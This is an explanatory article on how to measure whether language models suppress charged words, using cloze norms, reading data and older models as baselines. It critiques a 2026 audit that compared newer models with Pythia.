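# Human sentence completions and other baselines for detecting suppressed words in language models

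## What counts as a suppressed word

A language model is a program that takes the opening of a sentence and gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A chatbot writes by drawing from those probabilities one piece at a time. Developers deliberately change the probabilities by leaving some kinds of text out of the training data, training the model towards some styles of answer and away from others, and adding standing instructions. Any of these steps can make a particular word less likely where it would otherwise fit. Readers don't notice, because the model writes a different word and the sentence still reads normally.

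A word is suppressed in a context if some identifiable cause makes it less probable than it would otherwise have been. The words suspected of being suppressed are usually charged ones, such as slurs, sexual or violent terms and politically sensitive names. A researcher with access to a model can read the probability it gives a word, but has to estimate what that probability would have been without the cause. This estimate is called the baseline. It may come from how people complete the same sentence, how long they take to read the word, or another model (an audit of April 2026 used an older one).

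### From tokens to words

A model predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. A component called the tokeniser cuts text into these pieces. The models that Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), in *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, compared with human answers have lists of about 50,000 tokens. For each token on the list the network computes a score, the logit. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

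p(token) = e^(score of that token) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Pimentel and Meister (2024) point out in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* that the softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, because e to any power is positive. Suppression of a charged word is therefore always a matter of degree.

Many common words are single tokens, but a tokeniser splits other words into several. If it splits "carpet" into "car" and "pet", the model's probability for "carpet" is the probability of "car" multiplied by the probability of "pet" after "car". Since the second probability cannot exceed one, "carpet" calculated this way can never be more probable than "car", even in a sentence about vacuum cleaners. Nair and Oh (2026) use this example in *Clozing the Gap* to explain why they correct for the space that follows a word.

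The space matters because most current tokenisers attach it to the front of the next word. A token therefore shows where a word begins but not where it ends, so "car" with its leading space can be either the whole word or the start of "carpet". Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, proved that word probabilities computed only by multiplying token probabilities can add up to more than one. If a model gives probability 1 to an opening token and probability 1 to the fragment after it, the short word gets 1 and the long word gets 1 × 1 = 1, for a total of 2. Their practical example compares "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron", so "mat" comes out at least as probable as "matron". The low probability that "mat" should receive goes instead to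 the following word, "in", because "in" competes with the very likely "ron".

Oh and Schuler and Pimentel and Meister arrived at the same repair at about the same time:

p(word) = p(the word's tokens) × p(a new word begins after them) ÷ p(a new word begins before them)

In an invented example, the token "car" has probability 0.10. After it, 30 per cent of the probability goes to fragments such as "pet" and 70 per cent to tokens that start a new word. The chance that a new word would begin where "car" began was 98 per cent. The corrected probability is 0.10 × 0.70 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.07. When Pimentel and Meister reran two earlier lines of research with the correction, the measured quantities changed but the conclusions held. Those quantities were averages over whole texts. Omitting the correction could cause a larger error in an audit of single words, because a short charged word may also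 be the opening token of longer, innocuous ones. Its measured probability would then include theirs, making it look less suppressed than it is.

### Surprisal and shortfall

Word probabilities range over many orders of magnitude, so researchers put them on a logarithmic scale. A word's surprisal, measured in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability in its context. Each extra bit means the word is half as probable, so a word with probability one-half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability one in a thousand has about 10.

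The shortfall compares two probabilities for the same word in the same place:

shortfall = log2(baseline probability ÷ model's probability)

The shortfall equals the model's surprisal minus the baseline's. If the baseline probability of a word is 0.20 and the model gives it 0.02, surprisal rises from 2.3 bits to 5.6, so the shortfall is 3.3 bits. A negative shortfall means the model gives the word more probability than the baseline does. The shortfall depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a drop from 0.0002 to 0.00002 is also 3.3 bits. But a thousand sampled completions would probably not contain the word at either of those probabilities, whereas in the first example the count would fall from about 200 to about 20.

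A low probability alone does not show that a word is suppressed. Nair and Oh describe an earlier reading experiment with 216 sets of three sentences, in which the same word is more or less predictable depending on the context. In one set, "glasses" follows "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear", "She looks very different when she has to wear" or "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear". Across all the sets, people asked for the next word gave the intended one about 91 per cent of the time in the most predictable contexts, 20 per cent in the middle ones and 1 per cent in the least predictable. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a surprisal of 6.6 bits, but if the baseline is also 0.01, the shortfall is zero. Similarly, the musical term "appoggiatura" has a high surprisal in almost any sentence under almost any model, but this is not a sign of suppression because its baseline probability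 is also low.

Refusal is also different from suppression. An assistant that refuses declines the request in words that anyone can read and count, whereas one that suppresses a word still grants the request but is less likely to use that word. A refusal can nevertheless make a word look suppressed. If a researcher asks an assistant to finish a sentence and most of the probability goes to an opening such as "I can't", every possible completion looks improbable at that position, charged or not. The researcher can avoid this by measuring the word's probability after the assistant has begun the sentence.

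### A claim about what would have happened

Calling a word suppressed means comparing the actual model with one that may not exist. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) applies this logic to whether a word has its own token, a cause unrelated to taste or safety. The paper estimates how a word's log-probability would change if the tokeniser's vocabulary lacked that token. Each model has only one tokeniser, so one of the two log-probabilities is always missing. The paper estimates the missing value from similar tokens near the vocabulary cutoff. Common tokenisers add tokens in ranked order and stop at an arbitrary point, so the candidates just below the cutoff resemble those just above it.

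In models with 850 million parameters, giving a word its own token raised its log-probability by about 1 nat on average (1.4 bits, or a factor of 2.7 in probability). In models with under 100 million parameters, the effect reached 2.88 nats (4.2 bits), which is more than the 3.3 bits in the example above. Two models with different tokenisers could therefore differ by more than a bit on a word even if nobody tried to suppress it.

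Research on memorisation, meaning what a model retains from particular training documents, uses the same kind of comparison. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines the memorisation of a text as the expected performance on it of models trained with it, minus that of models trained without it. *TRAP* (2026) explains that what the models learn from the rest of the data cancels out, because both groups train on the same kind of data. It also cautions that a single pair of models gives an unbiased but noisy estimate, since the two also differ through chance in the training and in the choice of data.

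Each possible cause of suppression needs its own comparison in which that cause is absent. For a pretraining filter, a rule or classifier that removes text before training starts, the right comparison is a model with the same design and recipe trained on the unfiltered text. This requires a second training run. The research group EleutherAI did this, and the model card for *deep ignorance unfiltered* lists unfiltered baseline models beside the filtered ones. Ordinary benchmarks would be a poor substitute for this comparison, because in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* a blocklist filter removed about 10 per cent of the training data and did little harm to most scores.

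Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, so a researcher can check whether it suppressed a word by comparing the assistant with the base model. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of one reward may instead compare the assistant with a model that had the same post-training without that reward. For an instruction, the comparison is the same model without the instruction.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows one word through several of these causes. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced much of the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, that reward favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses and 66.7 per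 cent of goblin mentions, which works out at roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. (These are frequencies across all conversations, so a change in what users asked would move them as well.)

OpenAI withdrew the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company also added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes the instruction, which told Codex never to "talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were plainly relevant.

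Whether "goblin" counts as a suppressed word in Codex depends on the comparison. It is presumably suppressed relative to GPT-5.5 without the instruction against using the word, and anyone can check this because OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction. It may not be suppressed relative to a model from before GPT-5.1, because the instruction counteracts earlier overuse. Both comparisons are legitimate, so a claim of suppression is incomplete unless it includes the comparison used.

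The simplest case is a block applied while the model generates text. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a setting that adds a number between −100 and 100 to a chosen token's logit before the model draws its next token; −100 effectively bans the token. Adding b to a logit multiplies the token's odds by e^b. A setting of about −2.5 lowers the probability of a one-token word from 0.20 to 0.02, as in the earlier example, and raises the probability of every other token by a factor of about 1.2. The baseline doesn't have to be estimated, because setting the number back to zero recovers it. Blocking a token may not block the word, however. According to OpenAI's help page, the model may still produce the word by capitalizing it differently or by building it from other tokens. The page also gives an example in which penalizing "pot" in a sentence about making soup may lead the model to produce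 "saucepan".

A word can also be suppressed by several causes at once, and their effects add when measured in bits. If a base model gives a word a probability of 0.20, post-training lowers it to 0.08 and an instruction lowers it to 0.02, the shortfalls are 1.3 bits and 2.0 bits, for a total of 3.3 bits. Comparing the base model with the finished product gives only the total.

### What people write, what readers anticipate, what models predict

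Outsiders can seldom rerun a commercial model without the suspected cause of suppression, so they use another measure of how expected the word was. Smith and Levy (2011), in *Cloze but no cigar*, distinguished cloze, corpus and subjective probabilities. For studying suppression, it is useful to distinguish three senses of "expected": what people write in a blank, what readers anticipate as they read, and what a differently trained model predicts.

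In the cloze task, people fill in blanks in a text. W. L. Taylor introduced it in 1953 to measure how readable a passage was. He deleted words, asked people to restore them, and treated the passage as easy if many succeeded. The name comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the tendency to see a broken circle as whole. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on Taylor's paper, Taylor insisted on deleting words mechanically rather than having an examiner choose them, as in school tests. Psycholinguists have since applied the measure to single words, usually by giving people the start of a sentence and asking for the next word. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who supply it. If 20 people in 100 write "glasses", its cloze probability in that sentence is 0.20.

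Readers' anticipation is harder to measure. It is quick and graded, and it can favour several words at once, whereas the cloze task collects one untimed answer from each person. Someone who writes "couch" might have read "sofa" in the same place without trouble, but their answer counts only towards "couch". Nair and Oh add that people may never produce some low-frequency continuations, even though they read such words fairly often. Researchers infer anticipation mainly from how long people spend reading each word.

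A language model predicts from a training set far larger than anyone's reading, with exact access to every preceding word. It assigns separate probabilities to "couch" and "sofa" and to words no respondent would think of. Surprisal from such models predicts human reading behaviour and brain responses well, but that does not make a model's probabilities the same as a reader's expectations. In *What's surprising about surprisal*, Slaats and Martin (2025) used simulations to show why surprisal works so well and why relying on it exclusively can mislead theories of comprehension.

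A model can give a word less probability than people do even when the word is innocent. Jacobs and colleagues give the sentence "He hated bees and feared encountering a", which people most often completed with "hive". GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two older models, ranked "hive" third, behind "bee" and "swarm". It was missing from the top five of all three versions of Pythia, a family of research models. Tokenisation may partly explain this, because Jacobs and colleagues counted only the first token of each prediction, and two of the Pythia lists contain a bare "h", which could be the start of "hive" or "hornet". But across the full set of sentences, the models also usually gave people's answers less probability than people did. An auditor using a human baseline would therefore find shortfalls on many words that nobody had reason to suppress.

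## A 2026 audit that took an older model as its baseline

In April 2026 the website Morgin.ai published "Even 'uncensored' models can't say what they want", an audit of how much probability language models give to charged words. It compared recent models with models trained on openly published text, mainly Pythia-12B, which EleutherAI released in 2023.

The project began as an attempt to make money on the betting site Polymarket. The author, who posted the article on the discussion site Hacker News as llmmadness, explained that the plan was to "trade the word markets", which are bets on whether a public figure will say a particular word. The team took an "uncensored" model, altered so that it no longer refuses requests, and fine-tuned it to imitate Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones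 fixed. They hoped to simulate future briefings and use them to choose which words to bet on. This failed because the model "kept softening the charged word" however they fine-tuned it.

That first problem had a usable baseline. Leavitt speaks on camera, so the team could have set some briefings aside and compared how often each word appeared in them and in the simulated briefings. A lower rate in the simulated briefings would have shown that the imitation underused a word, although poor fine-tuning could produce the same gap as suppression. The published audit covered charged words in general, so there was no speaker whose word counts could serve as a baseline.

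### How the audit scored words

The audit covered 1,177 charged words in six categories, including slurs, sexual terms, and three political ones labelled anti-China, anti-America and anti-Europe. It placed each word in about four sentences, for 4,442 contexts in all. A GitHub listing describes what appears to be the same test, which measures how far a model lowers a charged word's probability in sentences where that word is the "obvious next token".

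The seven models were Pythia-12B, OLMo-2-13B from the Allen Institute for AI, Qwen3.5-9B from Alibaba, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-4-31B from Google, gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, and a version of Qwen with its refusals removed. *Research Reveals AI Models Show 'Flinch' Effect in Word Probability Allocation*, a short digest of the article that also carries llmmadness's name, quotes a passage with the same total, "seven pretrains from five labs". A "pretrain" is a model after pretraining and before any further training.

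The article used "flinch" to mean the gap between the probability a word deserves and the probability it gets, and scored it from 0 to 100, where 0 is supposed to mean no flinch. This score is harder to interpret than a shortfall in bits, because its meaning depends on how the probabilities were converted. A drop from 0.20 to 0.02 is 18 percentage points, and a drop from 0.002 to 0.0002 is less than a fifth of one point, yet both are shortfalls of 3.3 bits. Likely words dominate a score that adds up differences in probability, whereas rare words count as much as common ones in a score that uses logarithms. A category full of rare words can therefore score very differently under the two methods.

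One Hacker News commenter, looking at the article's six-sided chart, said that sexual terms had the highest scores. Another was surprised that the Gemma models consistently scored higher on the anti-Europe words than on the anti-China or anti-America ones. The article's title refers to the finding that the version of Qwen with its refusals removed did no better than the others.

The commenter who noticed the Gemma pattern guessed that Google had trained its models to be open to criticism of China and the United States. The pattern could also come from the test sentences. As examples of the kind of word in the anti-Europe category, the same comment mentions "Leopold", the Belgian king who ruled the Congo as his private possession, and "Amritsar", the Indian city where British troops massacred a crowd in 1919. Proper names like these become likely only in a fairly specific sentence. If the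 sentences for the anti-Europe words were slightly less specific than the others, the scores would be higher even with no difference in training.

### "The family faces immediate ..."

The article's main example is the sentence "The family faces immediate _____ without any legal recourse." The authors expected "deportation", but their model preferred "financial", which doesn't make sense in the sentence as printed. One commenter called the result "some sort of violent tick".

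A more ordinary explanation is that these models predict each token from only the preceding ones. Another commenter pointed out this difference from older models such as BERT, which fill a gap using the words on both sides. After "The family faces immediate", "financial" is a good prediction because the sentence could continue with "hardship" or "ruin". The phrase that makes "deportation" fit so well, "without any legal recourse", comes later.

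A next-token model can still take the later words into account if the researcher scores the whole sentence. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its successive words, so for each candidate the researcher multiplies

p(candidate after the opening) × p(rest of the sentence after the opening and the candidate)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "financial" a probability of 0.10 after the opening and "deportation" only 0.01. Suppose "without any legal recourse" then has a probability of one in ten thousand after "deportation" and one in a hundred million after "financial", where it is ungrammatical. The products are one in a million for the "deportation" sentence and one in a billion for the "financial" one. "Financial" is therefore ten times as likely as "deportation" to be the next word, but the finished sentence is a thousand times as likely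 with "deportation". The test described on GitHub compares the next-word probabilities, while a reader who sees the printed gap compares the finished sentences.

A third commenter defended the example. On this reading, Pythia and Qwen had both been fine-tuned on Leavitt's words and then given the same opening. Pythia's top choice was "deportation" and Qwen's was "financial". If so, the missing second half of the sentence cannot explain the difference, since neither model saw it, and the cause must lie in the models or their fine-tuning. That makes the example more interesting than its critics allowed, but it is still one sentence, and a difference in top choices can be small. If one model gives "deportation" a probability of 0.11 and "financial" 0.10, and the other gives the reverse, their top choices differ but the shortfall between them is only 0.14 bits.

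The example also fits poorly with the complaint about softening. A softer word for "deportation" would be something like "removal", whereas "financial" starts a sentence about a different misfortune. Another commenter objected that the article gave no other specific word swaps. A flinch score measures how much probability a charged word has lost, not which words gained it. The article nevertheless ended by describing such a model as a way to "shape what a billion users read without them noticing". That claim needs evidence that the probability moves to milder words for the same thing, which the scores alone can't provide.

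### The probability a word deserves

Several commenters criticized the article's definition of the flinch, which compares the probability a model gives a word with the probability the word deserves "on pure fluency grounds". One commenter, listed as Majromax on frontpage, a site that copies Hacker News threads, asked what this deserved probability was. A web search for the exact phrase "the family faces immediate" turned up "eviction", "grief", "challenges", "financial" and "uncertainty" as the next word. Another reader gave the sentence with the word missing to Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, which answered "eviction" and added that "deportation" could also work "depending on context".

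Neither check is a good baseline. The search gave a list of words without frequencies, and Claude has been through filtering and post-training, so it may underuse the same words. But both show that the sentence has several natural completions, which matters a lot if the audit treats the charged word as the "obvious" one. That would set the word's baseline probability close to one, so the shortfall would just be the model's surprisal. In the reading experiment with "glasses", a model that matched people's answers exactly would be suppressing nothing, yet against a baseline of one it would have shortfalls of 0.1 bits in the most predictable contexts, 2.3 in the middle ones and 6.6 in the least predictable.

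The digest quotes a more workable definition, in which a filtered model gives a charged word "a fraction of the probability an open-data pretrain puts there". This baseline is another model's probability, which anyone can measure. The two definitions can give quite different answers for the same word. In an invented example, an ideal judge of fluency would give a word a probability of 0.20, Pythia gives it 0.05 and a newer model gives it 0.01. The newer model's shortfall is 4.3 bits against the judge and 2.3 bits against Pythia. The remaining 2 bits are Pythia's own shortfall against the judge, although nobody suspects Pythia of having been made to avoid charged words.

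With Pythia as the reference model, a word can count as suppressed even when it isn't the best completion. After "The family faces immediate", "deportation" might reasonably get only a tenth of the probability, with the rest going to "eviction", "financial" and other words. If Pythia gives it 0.10 and a newer model gives it 0.01, the shortfall is still 3.3 bits.

Majromax considered two ways to repair the measure and rejected both. The first was to force the answer with an instruction such as "Finish this sentence with the word 'deportation'". This would test whether the model can produce the word on request, whereas the flinch is supposed to concern what it writes unprompted. The second was to count how often "deportation" follows "faces immediate" in a large collection of text. Majromax objected that this would privilege one collection over all others. The objection is fair, but it also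 applies to Pythia, whose probabilities come from the Pile, the collection of text on which EleutherAI trained it. The article treated the Pile as the best available source for a model that doesn't flinch. A more cautious claim would be that a newer model gives a word less probability than a model trained on the Pile does. This can be checked without deciding how probable the word should be.

Another comment raised a problem that no choice of text collection would solve. The commenter recalled a speech in which Harrison Butker, an American football player, set out to defy political correctness but still said "homemaker" instead of the blunter "housewife". Fluent writing already reflects the words people feel obliged to use. A model trained on it without any filter would learn the same habits, so a baseline built from ordinary text measures what people write after softening their own language.

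### Missing controls and different training data

Mort96 asked for a category of words that nobody would expect a model to avoid, such as the foods "sausage, juice, cauliflower and burrito". If those words also scored above zero, zero would be the wrong score to expect from a model that doesn't flinch.

This is the most serious objection, because it applies whichever baseline the audit uses. Suppose a newer model has an average shortfall of 3 bits on slurs compared with Pythia. If its average shortfall on foods is 0, the whole 3 bits needs an explanation specific to slurs. If it is 2.5 bits, most of the apparent flinch is a general difference between the two models, and only half a bit is specific to slurs. The slur score alone can't distinguish these cases. General differences are likely, since the models differ in age, size and tokeniser. Averaging over 4,442 contexts reduces the effect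 of a few odd sentences, but it would not remove a bias that affects all of them, such as one model's tokeniser lowering the probability of rare words.

The differences between categories partly make up for the missing controls. A penalty that affected all words equally could not make Gemma score higher on anti-Europe words than on anti-China words. The gap could come from training that targeted certain subjects, the rarity of the words, or the quality of the sentences. Separating these explanations would require ordinary words matched for rarity.

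Another commenter, nodja, objected that the newer models would "obviously not match the floor", meaning the open-data models, because they had learned from different data. A model that has seen little smut or hate speech, nodja argued, won't write it at the same rate merely because it has stopped refusing. This is only half right. If a developer filtered such text out of the pretraining data, the lower probability is suppression, and nodja has described its cause. But if a developer instead added a lot of code and mathematics, slurs would become a smaller share of the text and might become less probable without any being removed. The article's phrase "safety-filtered pretrain" assumes the first explanation, but comparing a newer model with Pythia can't show which is correct.

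In the first hours of the discussion, the author, llmmadness, did not answer the objections about the baseline, the controls or the training data. When one commenter called the choice of words odd and asked about anti-Israel terms and about "honkey" and "gringo" as slurs, llmmadness replied that "it's all in the repo", meaning the published code and word list.

### The model that no longer refused

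The comparison between Qwen and its altered version avoids most of these problems. The two models share a tokeniser, a size and a pretraining run, so age or training data cannot explain a difference in their scores. The undefined baseline also matters less, because the right probability for a given word is the same in both. If Qwen's tendency to refuse had been lowering the probability of charged words, removing the refusals should have lowered the flinch score, but the score did not fall.

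This supports a narrow version of the article's title. A model can stop refusing and remain just as unlikely to use a charged word, so someone who downloads an "uncensored" model for blunter prose may be disappointed. (Nodja thought most people wanted such models for another reason, such as getting an answer to a medical question on a plane with no internet.) "Can't say" is too strong, since a language model gives every token some probability. The comparison also doesn't show why the words were unlikely. The cause could be a filter, the general mix of Qwen's training data, or some part of post-training that survived the removal of refusals. Qwen may even give these words about as much probability as an unfiltered model of the same design would, in which case there would be no suppression for the alteration to undo.

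## Human completions compared with a model that had no safety training

Pythia, the main reference model in the April 2026 audit, had no post-training, so it is also good for testing the human baseline. If it assigns ordinary words a lower probability than people do, safety training cannot be the reason.

### How researchers collect cloze norms

Cloze norms are tables of the words people supplied to complete a set of unfinished sentences, with the share of people who supplied each word. Most of the comparisons below use the norms that Peelle, Miller and colleagues published in *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts* (2020). The earlier sets they list each had fewer than 500 sentences. The team studied speech perception and wanted sentences whose last word ranged from easy to hard to guess. They chose 615 words and tried to write at least four sentences for each, two that made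 the word predictable and two that did not. The sentences were eight to ten words long, and at least two people reviewed each one. The team then deleted the last word of each sentence, and the norms record only what respondents wrote in its place.

The respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The team divided the sentences into 61 lists of 50 and one of 35, paid $0.75 a list, and let people complete as many lists as they liked. Each sentence ended with a blank, and the instructions asked for "the first word that comes to mind, not the most interesting response". The team requested 105 answers per sentence so that at least 100 would be usable. It excluded six of the 309 participants because they were not native speakers of English. The other 303 lived in the United States, ranged in age from 21 to 72, and completed about 21 lists each. The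 norms contain 326,673 answers from these 303 people.

Automatic spelling correction missed too many errors, so the team checked the answers by hand. They counted "bee hive", "beehive" and "behive" as one answer, combined singulars with plurals where that seemed appropriate, and changed "deet" to "deer" in a sentence about a hunter and some antlers. When in doubt, they went by how the words sounded. They made 3,334 changes, about 1 per cent of the answers. They also left a few curse words out of the published lists but counted them in the totals.

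For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", 43 per cent of respondents wrote "hive", 19 per cent "swarm", 9 per cent "bee" and 4 per cent "beehive". Counting "beehive" as "hive" would raise the probability of "hive" from 0.43 to 0.47 and change any shortfall by 0.13 bits, so the merging rules matter little here. A word's cloze probability can also vary widely between sentences. For "song", it is 0.81 where a niece sings to honor her dead uncle, 0.50 after "a hit", and 0.03 in a sentence about the start of a competition.

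The procedure gives stable results. For the 619 German sentences of the *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database*, one group of people read the sentences and another heard them, and the cloze probability of the most common answer correlated at 0.95 between the groups. The procedure is also fairly cheap. At the rate Peelle and colleagues paid, 105 answers to a sentence cost about $1.60, so norms for all 4,442 contexts of the April audit would have cost about $7,000 before the website's fees. With those norms, the audit could have measured how often people gave each charged word instead of assuming it was the "obvious next token".

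### Norms for last words and norms for every word

Norms of this kind cover only the last word of a sentence written for the purpose. *The Provo Corpus* (Luke and Christianson, 2017) covers nearly every word of 55 short passages from news articles, science magazines and fiction. A respondent saw the first word of a passage and typed a guess at the second, then saw the first two words and guessed the third, and so on to the end. The 470 respondents, from Brigham Young University, each completed five passages, which gave about 40 guesses per word.

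Sets of sentence endings contain many contexts in which more than two-thirds of people agree on a word, but such contexts are rare in continuous text. For example, one Provo passage begins "With schools still closed, cars still buried and streets still". Only 7 per cent of respondents guessed the next word, "blocked", although 79 per cent supplied a verb, most often "closed" or "covered". An auditor will probably prefer sentence endings, because they can write a sentence that makes a charged word the likely ending. But the results then come from sentences in which the word is unusually predictable, and a model may behave differently in ordinary prose.

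A less obvious problem is that the blank at the end of the sentence shows respondents that their word has to finish it, whereas a model that predicts the next token isn't given that information. In the example about bees, Jacobs and colleagues list "new" among the five likeliest continuations for the second-smallest Pythia model in their comparison, and "black" and "bad" among the five likeliest for GPT-2. These are reasonable next words, since the text could go on to "a new hive", but they cannot fill the blank. Some of the model's probability therefore goes to words that respondents had no reason to write. The Provo task avoids this problem because its respondents had to give only the next word.

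### What Pythia gives to people's answers

*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares people's completions of the 3,085 sentences with the predictions of Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Jacobs and Grobol gave each model the same unfinished sentences and recorded the probability of the first token of every answer people had given. Psycholinguists made up the sentences, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the endings from the Pile.

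The model that matched people best had 2.8 billion parameters and was trained on the Pile with duplicate documents removed. Its probabilities had a Pearson correlation of 0.492 with the cloze probabilities and a Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, of 0.485. The Pearson correlation means that a linear relationship with the cloze probabilities accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the model's probabilities.

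Models agree with each other much more than they agree with people. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, used the same norms and found a Pearson correlation of 0.425 between people and a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The correlation between that model and GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on different text, was 0.92. Most of the disagreement between people and Pythia therefore seems to come from a difference between people and language models in general.

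A model that halved every cloze probability would still correlate perfectly with people, so a correlation cannot show whether the model's probabilities are too low. Jacobs and Grobol therefore also compared the probabilities directly. Many answers received about half their cloze probability, a shortfall of 1 bit. Words that three in four people supplied received about 0.25 from the model, a shortfall of log2(0.75 ÷ 0.25), or 1.6 bits. On average, words that one person in a hundred supplied and words that everybody supplied had roughly the same probability in the model as among people.

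Most answers are rare, so a plot of raw probabilities crowds them together near zero. To spread them out, Jacobs and Grobol repeated the analysis with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). A probability of 0.75 has log-odds of 1.1, 0.5 has 0, and 0.01 has −4.6. They first added one-millionth to every probability, because zero has no logarithm. A regression that allowed for differences between sentences and between answers gave a slope of 0.244 and an intercept of −2.275. The positive slope confirms that people and the model broadly agree about which answers are likelier. Jacobs and Grobol interpreted the large negative intercept to mean that the model spreads its probability more evenly than people do.

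Some of the gap arises because the cloze probabilities for a sentence cover only the words people gave, whereas the model also assigns probability to words nobody gave, such as "new" in the sentence about bees. Jacobs and Grobol removed this effect by dividing the model's probability for each answer by its total for all the human answers to that sentence. For example, if "hive" had a probability of 0.12 and all the human answers together had 0.60, the adjusted probability of "hive" would be 0.20. The adjustment barely changed the results, with a slope of 0.252 and an intercept of −2.572. The model still gave most answers too little probability, although it may have given slightly too much to those with the very highest cloze probabilities. Because both sets of probabilities now add up to one, some answers must get too much if others get too little. The remaining gap is a difference in how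 people and the model divide probability among the same answers.

Larger models ranked people's answers more accurately, with diminishing returns. One reason may be that they depend less on stock phrases. Jacobs and Grobol compared the models with a table of how often sequences of up to five words occur in Wikipedia. The correlation with this table fell from 0.57 for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion, and it was 0.18 for people's answers. But models of every size underestimated people's answers in a similar way. The April audit used a Pythia model more than four times as large as the largest one in this comparison, so the exact size of its underestimate is unknown.

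### Why the true gap is at least as large

Jacobs and Grobol scored each answer by its first token alone. About half of the answers people gave were single tokens in Pythia's vocabulary. The rest had two or more tokens, and the first token of a longer word is always at least as probable as the whole word.

Suppose that a model splits "hive" into "h" and "ive", gives "h" a probability of 0.06, and gives "ive" a probability of 0.5 after it. The probability of "hive" is then 0.03, but the first-token method counts 0.06, which makes the shortfall one bit too small. Single-token words can gain as well, in the way that "car" picks up the probability of "carpet". The method can therefore only flatter the model, and the true gap is at least as large as the one Jacobs and Grobol reported. (The exact formula for a word also divides by the chance that a new word begins at that point, but after "encountering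 a" this is so close to one that it makes almost no difference.)

First-token scoring is a problem for an audit because it inflates the probabilities of some words more than others. Tokenisers tend to split rare words, and many charged words are rare. If first-token scoring doubled the apparent probability of a slur and did not affect ordinary words, it would hide one bit of suppression. An audit should use whole-word probabilities with the correction for the following space, as Nair and Oh did for GPT-2.

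A Russian study found a similar gap in a model that predicted whole words. *Morphosyntactic but not lexical corpus-based probabilities can substitute for cloze probabilities* (Lopukhina, Lopukhin and Laurinavichyute, 2021) compared cloze answers for 1,218 words in 144 sentences with the predictions of an LSTM, an older type of neural network, whose vocabulary was the 500,000 most frequent words in its training text. The average probability of the word that actually came next was almost the same for people (0.184) and the model (0.195), but the model gave lower probabilities than people did to the words people agreed on most.

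To find out why, Lopukhina and colleagues looked at 53 words with cloze probabilities above 0.7 to which the model gave less than 0.3. The average probability was 0.84 for people and 0.14 for the model, a shortfall of 2.6 bits. They picked these words because of the mismatch, so the typical gap is smaller. In about a third of the cases, the model's most probable word was the same as people's, but it also gave a lot of probability to other plausible words. For example, one sentence describes a man opening a can on the bumper of his car. 94 per cent of people answered "car", but the model gave it a probability of only 0.25, a shortfall of 1.9 bits, because it also gave probability to the Russian words for "SUV" and "jeep". In most of the other cases, the word people gave ranked second or third in the model.

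### Earlier findings and attempts to close the gap

Jacobs and McCarthy (2020) had noticed the pattern some years before the Pythia comparison. In *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction*, they compared three neural models with answers that Luke and Christianson had collected. The models followed people's choices closely but gave them too little probability, especially for content words such as nouns and verbs. Nearly all charged words are content words, so an auditor who compared them with ordinary words like "the" and "of" would underestimate the normal gap.

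In 2024, Jacobs and colleagues found the same underestimation on the norms of Peelle and colleagues. They also checked whether the models ranked the answers in the same order as people did, and often they did not. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model's top answer matched people's most common answer only 28 per cent of the time.

In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) measured the distance between people and models on the Provo passages, using whole words sampled from each model. Their measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. When Ilia and Aziz split the human answers into two groups, the average distance between the groups was 0.42. The distance from people was 0.64 for GPT-2, 0.61 for BLOOM, a much larger base model, and 0.76 for ChatGPT.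 Sharpening GPT-2's probabilities, which makes likely words likelier, only reduced its distance to 0.61.

If models differ from people because they have never learned from several people's answers to the same sentence, training on such answers should reduce the difference. Eisape, Zaslavsky and Levy (2020), in *Cloze Distillation*, tried this with a small LSTM. During training they penalised the model both for its surprisal on the next word and for its divergence from people's answers, and they varied the weight of the two penalties. The divergence is an average of the log ratio that defines the shortfall, weighted by how many people gave each word. On passages that the model had not trained on, the divergence fell only from 3.8 to 3.6, and it was lowest when people's answers made up 65 per cent of the penalty. GPT-2's divergence was 2.3 without any such training. But Eisape and colleagues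 had fewer than 2,700 contexts to train on, compared with roughly 100 million samples in the LSTM's original training.

Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) later had more success in *Learning to vary*. They trained GPT-2 and an assistant, Mistral-7B-Instruct, on human answers to most of the Provo passages and tested the models on the rest. GPT-2's distance from people fell from 0.607 to 0.550. Mistral's fell from 0.812 to 0.499, not far from the distance of 0.443 between two groups of people. Training the models on the original text of the passages instead hardly changed the distances, so the improvement came from the human answers rather than familiarity with the style.

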